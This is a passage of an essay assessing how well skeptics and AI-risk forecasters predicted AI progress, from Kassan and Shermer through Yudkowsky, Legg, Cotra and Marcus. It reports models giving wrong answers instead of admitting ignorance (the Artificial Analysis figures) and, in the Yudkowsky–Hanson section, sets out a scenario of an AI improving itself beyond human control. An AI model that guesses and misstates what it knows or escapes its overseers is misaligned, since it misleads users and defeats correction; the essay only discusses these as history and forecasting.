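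Enthusiasts often replied that faster computers would solve these difficulties. Kassan answered that even with unlimited computing power "we wouldn't know what to do with it", because the programs didn't exist. He was partly right, since GPT-3 relied on a network design that researchers at Google published only in 2017. But more computing power was a large part of what had been missing. The basic training method, backpropagation, had been around since the 1980s, and the winning ImageNet network of 2012 combined it with much faster hardware and far more labeled pictures than anyone had in that decade.

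Kassan was just as dismissive of the idea that intelligence might emerge from size. He wrote that three million cockroaches together would only make a large cockroach colony, that connecting their brains would do no better, and that some animals with brains as large as ours have no language. He called emergence "nothing but hopeful speculation". It was speculative in 2006, and size alone still isn't enough, because an untrained network of any size is useless. But GPT-3 gained new abilities mainly because it was much larger than GPT-2. A forecaster in 2006 could reasonably have thought such gains from size unlikely, but Kassan treated them as almost impossible.

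### What Kassan got right

He was much better on particular projects. The most ambitious was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people type in what everyone knows. Lenat predicted that by 1994 Cyc would contain 30% to 50% of "consensus reality" and be learning by reading, and that by 2001 it would have knowledge of human breadth and depth. A 1990 progress report postponed even the foundation for true AI to 2015 at the earliest. Lenat's main collaborator, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and later said that people generally viewed Cyc as a failure. In 2002 the project's website still quoted Lenat as being "on the threshold of success".

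Kassan explained why this approach was so hard. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and he cited Terry Winograd's pairs of sentences that nobody can interpret without knowing about the world. Experts don't work by consulting explicit rules, so a program built from such rules would behave like a beginner. Programs now handle ordinary language well, but they learned to do so from huge amounts of text, not from Cyc's hand-entered facts.

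Kassan was also right about Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its builders hoped it would show the intelligence of a six-month-old baby and eventually that of a two-year-old, but it never behaved like a typical six-month-old. Kassan added that a robot imitating a toddler would not grow into an adult, because a toddler already has a whole human brain.

Kassan also doubted that anyone would reach AI by simulating the brain. Scientists had spent about forty years studying a roundworm with some three hundred nerve cells, yet nobody had a working computer model of its nervous system. Henry Markram was far more hopeful. His Blue Brain project had simulated a small piece of rat brain, with about 10,000 nerve cells, and in 2008 he said, "Now we just have to scale it up." His team expected to start simulating a whole brain within a few years. The AI systems of the 2020s draw very little on this kind of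 work, so people who took Kassan's advice to ignore brain simulation lost nothing.

### Shermer's prediction

In his 2012 column, Shermer predicted that AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence. His main reason was that scientists couldn't explain how the roundworm thinks, let alone how a person does. Like Kassan, he assumed people would have to understand a mind before they could build one. The column ends with a joke: "My prediction for the Singularity: we are 10 years away ... and always will be."

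As a forecast, the joke can't fail in any particular year. It fits the field as a whole, since many forecasters have put AI about twenty years ahead of whenever they were writing, but not its target, Kurzweil, who has kept the same dates for decades. He predicts the singularity for the 2040s, so Shermer may still be right that it won't arrive.

Shermer's estimate of "centuries" is easier to judge, and it looks like one of the largest errors of the period. The ImageNet result came later in the same year as his column. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers, three of them at UC San Diego, have since argued in a commentary for Nature that today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Plenty of people disagree, but it would make little sense to argue about whether AI has already arrived if it were hundreds of years off.

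Shermer applied the hype discount to danger as well. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), he wrote that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left time to add safeguards, and that apocalyptic predictions had a "zero percent historical success rate". This base rate is flawed because nobody would be alive to count a correct prediction of human extinction. It also groups AI with every failed doomsday prediction, whatever the reasons behind each one. Émile Torres, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, called a related article by Shermer "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). Whether or not AI is dangerous, Shermer was forecasting that progress would stay gradual, and GPT-3 appeared three years later.

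### Skeptics who expected progress

Not everyone in the movement shared Shermer's timetable. In *Singularity University* (2009), the neurologist and skeptical blogger Steven Novella welcomed the opening of Kurzweil's school of that name. Like his colleagues, he criticized Kurzweil's health advice, and he thought there was no good evidence for the 230 or so supplements Kurzweil was taking to live longer. But he didn't let this decide his view of AI. He agreed that computers would eventually out-think people, and thought Kurzweil's date of about 2050 might be off by "a few decades" at most. His forecast has held up far better than Shermer's.

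A year later Novella tried to settle an argument between Kurzweil and Myers. The press had reported that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020, and Myers had attacked him for it. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers answered that he didn't care, because Kurzweil had given no good reason for any date. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), Novella mostly sided with Myers on the biology. Kurzweil had argued that the brain can't be too complicated because the genome that produces it holds so little information. Novella pointed out that a brain also needs input from the body and the outside world to organize itself. This was a good objection to Kurzweil's route to AI, but it had no bearing on whether another route might work. Myers's reply about dates contained no forecast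 either.

Novella also doubted smooth exponential progress for a more general reason: he suggested that in some fields, each further 1% of improvement might be ten times as hard as the last. His example was speech recognition, which he said had stalled. That was fair in 2010, but speech recognition improved rapidly over the next few years as companies switched to deep learning. It is hard to tell from a plateau alone whether the method has reached its limits or the problem itself is hard.

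In *AI and Scaffolding Networks* (2019), Novella still expected human-level AI eventually but thought AI might stay specialized for the time being. GPT-3 appeared the following year. He did better in predicting that people would argue for a long time about whether general AI had arrived, a prediction he recalled in *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024).

Skeptic also published a dissenting article, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Graves (2017) argued that the necessary breakthroughs might be 15 years away, or 50, or more. He reasoned that building an intelligent machine might be easier than reverse-engineering the brain, because evolution had made the brain more complicated than it needed to be. His range was vague, but it was more useful than Shermer's "centuries" because it gave readers reason to prepare for several possibilities.

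Horgan moved in the other direction, from belief to doubt. In 1984, as a magazine editor, he worked on an article predicting that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* quotes him recalling that he once believed the "myth of AI". Later disappointments made him a doubter, and he remained one in December 2020, about six months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. In 2023, according to Mind Matters' *Once a Supporter, Science Writer Airs Doubts About Free Will* (2023), ChatGPT made Horgan wonder whether he was just "ChatGPT-Me", but this was self-doubt rather than a new forecast for AI.

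Clear retractions from organized skeptics are hard to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is not part of the movement, doubted Kurzweil's steady march of progress in *The Singularity Is Far*, but in *On being wrong about AI* he says that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence, and took a position at OpenAI. He adds that even in hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. This partly defends the skeptics' doubts in 2006 but doesn't excuse their confidence, because someone with no way to predict the outcome also had no grounds for saying "centuries".

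### Kassan after deep learning

Kassan returned to the subject in 2017 with *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*. After decades of disappointment, he wrote, AI had "finally produced some impressive results". One of his examples was Deep Blue's chess victory, which had happened nine years before he wrote that the field had nothing but promises and failures. (He also credited Deep Blue with winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which a different IBM system, Watson, had done.)

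Kassan's new argument was about what counts as intelligence. He thought AI had become artificial in the way that artificial grass is, which only looks like grass, whereas artificial light is real light. He accepted that someone might create real intelligence one day, though it might be as unlikely as an elevator to a satellite.

In December 2019 Kassan reviewed a book by Melanie Mitchell. His review was titled *Ten Years Away* and subtitled "…and Always Will Be", as in Shermer's joke. He now called deep learning programs "astonishingly successful", but repeated that nobody could test them on every input. (He miscalculated again, giving 2³²⁶ possible inputs for a grid that has 2⁶⁴⁸.) He also wrote that no AI program could begin to make sense of a photograph that tells a story, such as one of a soldier's homecoming. He was right at the time, but AI programs could do this within a few years.

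In 2006 Kassan described natural language as so far an "insurmountable barrier" for AI. In *Chatbots and the Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence* (Skeptic, 2024), published after ChatGPT appeared, he agreed that chatbots produced astonishingly convincing language, but said they did it by matching patterns and understood nothing. He compared them to an illusionist, who gets no closer to real magic by improving. He expected larger networks and more text to bring little noticeable improvement, and called chatbots "a blind alley leading to a dead end".

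Kassan tried to show that ChatGPT lacked a model of the world by asking it whether people can touch their left elbow with their left hand. One version answered yes, but the next version he tried correctly answered no. He reported the correct answer but kept his conclusion, even though the answer is evidence against it. Both versions failed his other test, a game of chess, by the fifth move or sooner.

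Kassan's verdict stayed the same from 2006 to 2024, but his reasons changed. In 2006 he mostly argued that machines couldn't do certain things, a claim that later events could disprove. By 2024 he mostly argued that machines did those things without understanding. He may be right about that, but the argument is much less useful for forecasting what AI will do next.

### Right about the projects, wrong about the field

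A critic can be right about nearly every project and still be wrong about the field, because the field succeeds if just one approach works. Suppose researchers try ten unrelated approaches, each with a 10% chance of success. Someone who predicts failure every time will be right about nine of the ten on average. Yet the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Real approaches to AI are related, and Kassan could reply that they all failed because nobody knew enough about intelligence to build it. If so, each failure would have been evidence against the next attempt. But Cyc failed largely because people can't write down everything they know, and a network that learns from examples doesn't require them to. Kassan could have taken Cyc's failure as a reason to look more closely at neural networks.

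Debunkers also tend to study the people who make the loudest promises. Kassan followed Lenat's claims through two decades of papers, interviews and web pages. He told his readers that neural networks usually had about a hundred connections. In the year his article came out, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published an influential method for training networks with many layers. Six years later, Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest with a neural network.

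## The people alarmed about AI before 2020

While Kassan was following Lenat's promises, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was making bigger ones. In 2000 he helped found an institute to build a machine smarter than people. He soon came to believe that it would probably kill everyone unless its builders first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working on that problem, and his discussion site LessWrong attracted others who worried about it. Open Philanthropy later became a major funder of research on the danger.

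Like Kurzweil, most of these people took seriously the idea that powerful AI might arrive within decades. Hardly anyone was right about all three of whether AI would matter, when it would come, and how people would build it.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's first dated forecast was about nanotechnology. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse them. He wanted superintelligent AI to come first because he saw it as the only protection. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute began designing a programming language for this AI, called Flare, which according to its documentation would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle.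 In 2005 he was still describing the few brilliant programmers he would need to implement his theory of intelligence.

None of this work seems to have contributed to today's AI. Anyone who discounted Yudkowsky's claims in 2001 to allow for hype would have made very good forecasts.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected these examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), when Yudkowsky was telling people that AI was almost certain to kill them all. Garfinkel thought readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject. He admitted that he had chosen bad predictions on purpose and that it was somewhat unfair to bring up what a 20-year-old had written. But the nanotechnology forecast resembled the later one about AI, since in both cases Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a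 new technology would soon end the world. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. According to Garfinkel, though, the mistake Yudkowsky writes about is that he was slow to see the danger of AI, and he has never publicly reckoned with the dates he got wrong.

### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky expected something like "a brain in a box in a basement". He thought a small team would find a few deep insights, combine them with published research, and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and it would soon be far beyond human control. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating progress from computing power and from what Hanson called "content", roughly data.

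Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He guessed that it would take some years to push an AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it got nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

Yudkowsky, like Kurzweil, relied partly on the small size of the genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte. Genome size was a much better guide than Kassan's comparison with Windows, because the program that trains a modern network is short. But as Garfinkel points out, a short program may need an enormous amount of computing to run, and we can't infer that amount from the size of the genome.

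Yudkowsky also argued from chimpanzees. Their brains have mostly the same design as ours, yet they do no science, so he inferred that a small improvement in design could make a huge difference. The same comparison could also have suggested that size matters, which was Hanson's side of the argument, because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that a few people with little computing power would produce a sudden takeoff. The former Vox journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) reports in *The AI people have been right a lot* that companies are on track to spend $650 billion to $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Yudkowsky could still be right about the takeoff itself, since an AI may yet start to improve itself very quickly.

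Hanson had a better idea of what AI would need, but not of which projects would succeed. He praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. He also used a version of the hype discount. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that innovation mostly consists of many small steps and that, from the outside, the current AI boom looks no different from earlier ones. He may well be right about the small steps, but the comparison with earlier booms was a poor guide to one that produced programs able to write, translate and hold a conversation.

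### Shane Legg's forecast of 2028

Shane Legg shared Yudkowsky's alarm but wanted to build the technology anyway. He had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of superintelligent machines, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. TIME reports that he went on to lead the company's work on AGI safety. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered virus or bacterium.

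At the end of that year, Legg said he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail toward later dates. Its peak, the most likely year, was 2025, and its mean was 2028. The median of such a curve lies between the two, here around 2027. When an interviewer asked him for probabilities, he gave 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

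Legg also made a nearer-term forecast that is easier to check. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems it hadn't met before. By the end of 2019 researchers had systems that could do each of these things to some degree, but nobody had combined them. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm. So Legg's forecast was about three years too early, though some readers think a serious effort could have met his deadline.

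With two years left, Legg's 2011 guess of 2028 looks very good. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI to follow within a decade. "Minimal AGI" may be a slightly easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

He was less accurate about how it would happen. Like Kurzweil, he extrapolated computing power, and that part of his forecast was right. But he was also excited by the neuroscience of the mid-2000s and expected its discoveries to supply much of the design. DeepMind later dropped most of its brain-inspired research, and little of that research went into language models.

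Legg also disagreed with Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI improving itself in a basement. He thought the builders of a human-level AI would probably scale it up themselves before it began to improve itself. He worried that by the time most researchers took the danger seriously, companies and governments might be in an arms race.

### The same questions for enthusiasts and skeptics

Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong member who asked Legg for his probabilities, emailed similar questions to dozens of researchers in 2011 and 2012. In the later version, given in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Because skeptics and enthusiasts answered much the same questions at about the same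 time, their replies are easier to compare than most forecasts of the period.

| Person | 10% / 50% / 90% chance of human-level AI | Extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" soon after human-level AI |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | Under 1% |
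| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | In 20 / 100 / 200 years | 0.1% |
| David Plaisted, University of North Carolina | No date, but later than people think | Other disasters more likely |
| Hector Levesque, University of Toronto | "No idea" | Low |
| Pat Hayes, Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Rejected the question | Zero |

Legg's median is more than twenty years earlier than any other in the table, but he was less unusual than the table suggests. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that 20 of the 37 people Kruel interviewed gave all three dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Many of these people were working specifically on human-level AI, a group that was also unusually optimistic in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. The medians also leave out everyone who declined to give dates, including several of the most skeptical. One of them, Peter Bentley of University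 College London, said he wished the field were on track to create "something as clever as a frog".

Two of the skeptics appealed to the field's record. Plaisted wrote that human-level AI always comes later than people expect. Levesque thought that awareness of the risks was low because the technology was "well behind what was predicted in the past". An anonymous respondent said that AI had reached an impasse and needed a new Newton or Einstein. These were reasonable summaries of the previous fifty years, but the ImageNet result soon made them a poor basis for forecasting the next ten.

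Kruel also asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years. Levesque chose reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Language models reached that in the early 2020s by most ordinary tests, which by his rule would put human-level AI in the late 2020s, very close to Legg's date. Levesque could have given a better forecast than "no idea" by combining his milestone with a guess about when machines would learn to read.

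Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, best predicted which methods would work. He wrote that Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, among others, were "on the right track" with their models of learning in the brain. His dates were still fairly late, but he was forecasting when AI would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, which was a harder test than most forecasters set.

On extinction, most of Kruel's respondents agreed with Hayes more than with Legg. That question remains open.

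### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Some doubters belonged to the alarmed community itself. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people had strong incentives to say AGI was near, whatever the evidence, because saying so brought them money and attention. Her examples included a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She also objected that some of her colleagues kept their technical reasons for expecting AGI soon secret, in case sharing them helped someone build it, so nobody could check their reasoning.

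Taylor did not mean that everyone involved was consciously lying. She compared the situation to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not its operator believes in it. She also said she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon were any good.

Some readers replied that one could write an equally persuasive essay about the opposite bias. Researchers who remembered the AI winters were afraid of losing funding and credibility if they promised too much. One commenter listed Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as leading figures who said AGI was far away.

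I think Taylor's argument had a more basic limit, which is that it gave no reason by itself to think AI was far off. If people would announce that AI is near regardless of the facts, their announcements are worthless as evidence, and a listener should go back to whatever they would have believed without them. To conclude that AI was far off, Taylor also needed her low opinion of the technical arguments, and that opinion turned out badly.

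In 2025 two people who had argued on her side returned to the discussion. One had predicted in 2019 that public opinion would turn against AI and that legitimate research would lose funding, but now admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact and said that even the boosters had been right about the direction. The other also admitted underestimating progress, but still expected no sudden, self-improving explosion of intelligence by 2037. The essay's supporters had thus largely given up their doubts about progress but kept their doubts about Yudkowsky's scenario. Events so far are compatible with that position.

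### Cotra's estimate and the quarrel over it

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI. She defined this as software that would raise world economic growth from about 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

Cotra began with estimates of how much computation the brain performs, and of how much evolution needed to produce it. From these she derived a range of guesses about the computation required to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. She then asked when somebody would be able to afford it:

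Effective computation available = largest training budget × computation per dollar × gain from better methods

All three quantities on the right grow over time. Transformative AI becomes possible once their product exceeds the requirement. Because the requirement was so uncertain, the forecast covered a wide range of dates.

Yudkowsky thought trying to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, as Cotra had, was hopeless. In a 2021 reply he argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing is needed at each level of knowledge. He said that only the first can be extrapolated from a graph, and that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. If forced to choose, he would say Cotra's date was too late.

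He renewed the complaint in 2025 on LessWrong. He said Open Philanthropy had put its money and reputation behind the view that AI was more than thirty years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining everything. People who had worked there or knew it well disputed this. One wrote that many of the staff had expected AI sooner, and that most of the money for AI safety went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but didn't want anyone to repeat it. They feared that outsiders would hear that AI was important and overlook the danger.

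If that recollection is right, Taylor was correct that people were concealing their views, but the concealed views were better than the public ones. Taylor had seen incentives to exaggerate how close AI was, while Yudkowsky saw incentives to play it down. He pointed out that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind, the prizes went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Because both could find examples, we can't infer much about dates from incentives.

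It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky's own dates were better than Cotra's. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky's answer was that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things, but a bet at even odds is a forecast. If we treat it as a median of 2030 for powerful AI, he will be closer than Cotra if such AI arrives before 2040. I expect him to win that comparison, though he would lose the bet if powerful AI came and people survived it.

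Cotra's report looks much better when compared with outsiders' forecasts. It projected that the largest training runs would cost $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects expected $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million by 2030, which was far too low. Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky had also singled out deep learning in 2016, when he wrote that a few broadly applicable approaches might bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Three of the advisers he relied on were the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

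### Why they missed neural networks

People on LessWrong had less excuse than Kassan for ignoring neural networks. They believed that the brain was a machine and that computing power was growing fast, and many of them read technical papers for pleasure. Yet when Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008, he mostly treated them as a mistake. He objected mainly that nobody could see how they reached their answers, so nobody could safely trust them with great power. He also thought they were far from producing anything impressive, and he has since admitted that he got the timing wrong.

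The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, asks why he and nearly everyone else failed to see deep learning coming, when a few people such as Jürgen Schmidhuber and Hans Moravec did. He usually trusts a clear trend, but he can't remember any chart of neural network performance from those years, and wonders "what graph should I have believed".

He attributes this to what he calls an epistemic trap. A very general method needs a lot of data and computing before it works well. While both are scarce, researchers get better results from narrower programs that have human knowledge built in. The general method therefore does worse in every comparison, attracts little money, and accumulates a record of failure. Computers keep getting cheaper, but nobody takes the method seriously enough to notice that it has become affordable. Then one day a single graphics chip is enough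 for it to beat the best rival, and its success seems sudden.

If gwern is right, neural networks failed partly because of the conditions under which people tested them, and those who applied the hype discount treated the failures as a fact about the networks themselves. This is the best case I know of against reasoning from AI's broken promises. But supporters of any failed idea can say that it only needs more computing power, and gwern concedes that in the 1990s the supporters of neural networks had no compelling way to prove it. A forecaster could have used the argument to justify giving neural networks a modest chance of success, but not to justify confidence in them.

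It also softens Garfinkel's criticism without removing it. Yudkowsky could hardly have known in 2008 that computing power and data would matter so much, but he could have recognized that he didn't know, as Hanson was telling him at the time.

### How far to trust people who were early

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's essay, arguing that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that most people have no embarrassing AI forecasts from 2001 because they weren't thinking about AI then. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought it made sense to correct for this and keep paying attention to his arguments, because finding the right questions is harder than assigning good probabilities to the answers.

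Rohin Shah answered that the probabilities can matter enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, which was Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's view, then preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity makes a difference only in the one future in 10,000 where AI doesn't do so first. If the chance is 50%, the same work makes a difference in half of all futures and is 5,000 times as valuable. Garfinkel later wrote that if he were to redo the essay, he would either argue more fully for his advice on deferring to Yudkowsky or leave it out.

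Matthews ended up close to Ngo's position. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, but everyone was talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that the movement was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. The people he had met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who went on to shape the personality of its model, Claude.

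He now calls his error "extremely, extremely obvious" and blames two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. He considered self-driving cars worth thinking about, because companies were testing them, but not a machine that could outsmart people.

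His admission is narrower than his title suggests. He doesn't concede that the people he met were right about the danger, a question they disagreed about then and still do. He thinks speculation of this kind is usually unreliable, and mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1990s, as a case where it went badly wrong. He also now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, so he has some reason to be generous.

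He does concede that they were right to think AI might become hugely important, and soon. Being open to that possibility did not require an accurate prediction of when AI would arrive or a correct theory of how it would work, and it was more useful than either to someone choosing a career in 2015. But the same openness had also led Yudkowsky to expect nanotechnology by 2010 and to spend years on plans for an AI that his team never came close to building.

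## Gary Marcus's list of deep learning's limits

Gary Marcus knew far more about neural networks than Kassan or Shermer. He was a cognitive scientist at New York University who had been experimenting on them since the 1990s, and he later founded two AI companies. In November 2012, soon after the ImageNet result, he responded to the excitement in a New Yorker article, *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* He called deep learning important and useful, but "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to make logical inferences. He added that it was a long way from using abstract knowledge about what objects are and what they are for.

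Marcus thought the most powerful systems would use deep learning as one element among many, and he gave IBM's Watson as an example. Ten years later he listed Watson among AI's disappointments, because IBM had promoted it as a revolution in medicine and then sold it off in parts.

In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus explained what he thought deep learning was missing. Ordinary software manipulates symbols according to rules. A program with the rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for any y, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus believed that human minds do something similar, and that AI would need both learned patterns and explicit rules.

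### The ten limits

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) gave the fullest version of the argument and wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He traced many of its problems to a weakness he had found in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy numbers. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he tested them on odd numbers, a network given 15 (1111) would answer 14 (1110). It had not learned to copy the last digit, because that digit was never 1 in training.

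A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks could generalize between their training examples but not beyond them, and he thought this was still true of the much larger networks of 2018. His paper lists ten limits.

| Limit | What Marcus meant in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry for data | People can use a new word after hearing one definition, but networks needed thousands of examples or more | Partly overtaken |
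| Shallow, with little transfer | A network that had mastered a game could fail after a small change to the game | Overtaken |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks treated a sentence as a string of words and missed how clauses fit inside one another | Overtaken |
| Poor at open-ended inference | Networks could find an answer stated in a text but struggled to work out what it left unsaid | Overtaken |
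| Not transparent | Nobody could say in human terms what most of the numbers in a network meant | Still true |
| Cut off from prior knowledge | Networks learned each task from its own data, with no easy way to add known facts such as Newton's laws | Partly overtaken |
| Unable to tell causes from correlations | Networks learned that height and vocabulary go together in children, but not why | Partly overtaken |
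| Dependent on a stable world | Networks suited Go, with its fixed rules, better than politics or economics | Partly overtaken |
| Not fully trustworthy | Networks were right about most cases but easy to fool | Still true |
| Hard to engineer with | Developers could not guarantee that a network would work in new circumstances | Still true |

Marcus had good evidence for these complaints. In one experiment he cites, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 language systems on questions about passages of text. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In another experiment, a program that could play the Atari game Breakout failed after researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

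### How the limits stand in late 2026

The clearest evidence against three of the limits comes from mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

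Alpöge guided the approach, but a system that could not draw new inferences or keep track of nested arguments could not have done its share of the work. Claude is a general-purpose system that also chats and writes software, so the proof counts against the claim about transfer too. Proofs are an unusual kind of inference because a computer can check them, but language models had already become good at everyday inference from text, including the pronoun puzzles of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which many people had thought would require common sense.

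Four limits are harder to judge because Marcus was right about how networks learn but too pessimistic about what they would be able to do. One is the need for large amounts of data. Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and said deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition like that. Language models can now learn a word this way within a single conversation, but they acquire the ability by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

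On prior knowledge, Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on such questions and that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use it for them. Models now answer them easily because their training text contains so much human knowledge, but developers still have no dependable way to write a single fact into a network and keep every later answer consistent with it. Models can also explain why taller children know more words, though this doesn't settle whether they understand causes in general. A network's knowledge still goes out of date once its training stops, but most chatbots can now search the web.

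The three remaining limits are about whether people can rely on a network's answers. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a network uses, but they can't explain most of its answers.

On trust, the research firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of responding that it doesn't know, as a share of the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

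These figures support Marcus's complaints about trust and engineering. A company that replaces one leading model with another might get one that guesses nearly fifteen times as often when it lacks the answer. But the 4% figure suggests that guessing is not a fixed property of deep learning.

### The tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3

The best-documented part of Marcus's critique is a set of short prompts that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used to expose language models' mistakes. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus tested GPT-2 by giving it the start of sentences to complete. When one described two trophies on a table and another being added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It ended a sentence about a broken water bottle with a few drops of beer being left behind. Marcus called GPT-2 a "monumental experiment"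 in the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. He said the experiment had so far failed and thought it was time to invest in other approaches. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid approach that would reason over stored knowledge with explicit models of the world.

GPT-3 came out that May. OpenAI never gave Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported the most striking failures and concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". Marcus and Davis argued that it worked by a kind of cutting and pasting. They said it had continued a story about mixing cranberry and grape juice with "You are now dead" because phrases like that often follow phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it."

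They also wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit". The network had grown a hundredfold, but the text had grown much less. One of their prompts, about buying a toy top for a boy called Jack who already has one, came from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, and they wrote that it was still beyond AI nearly fifty years later.

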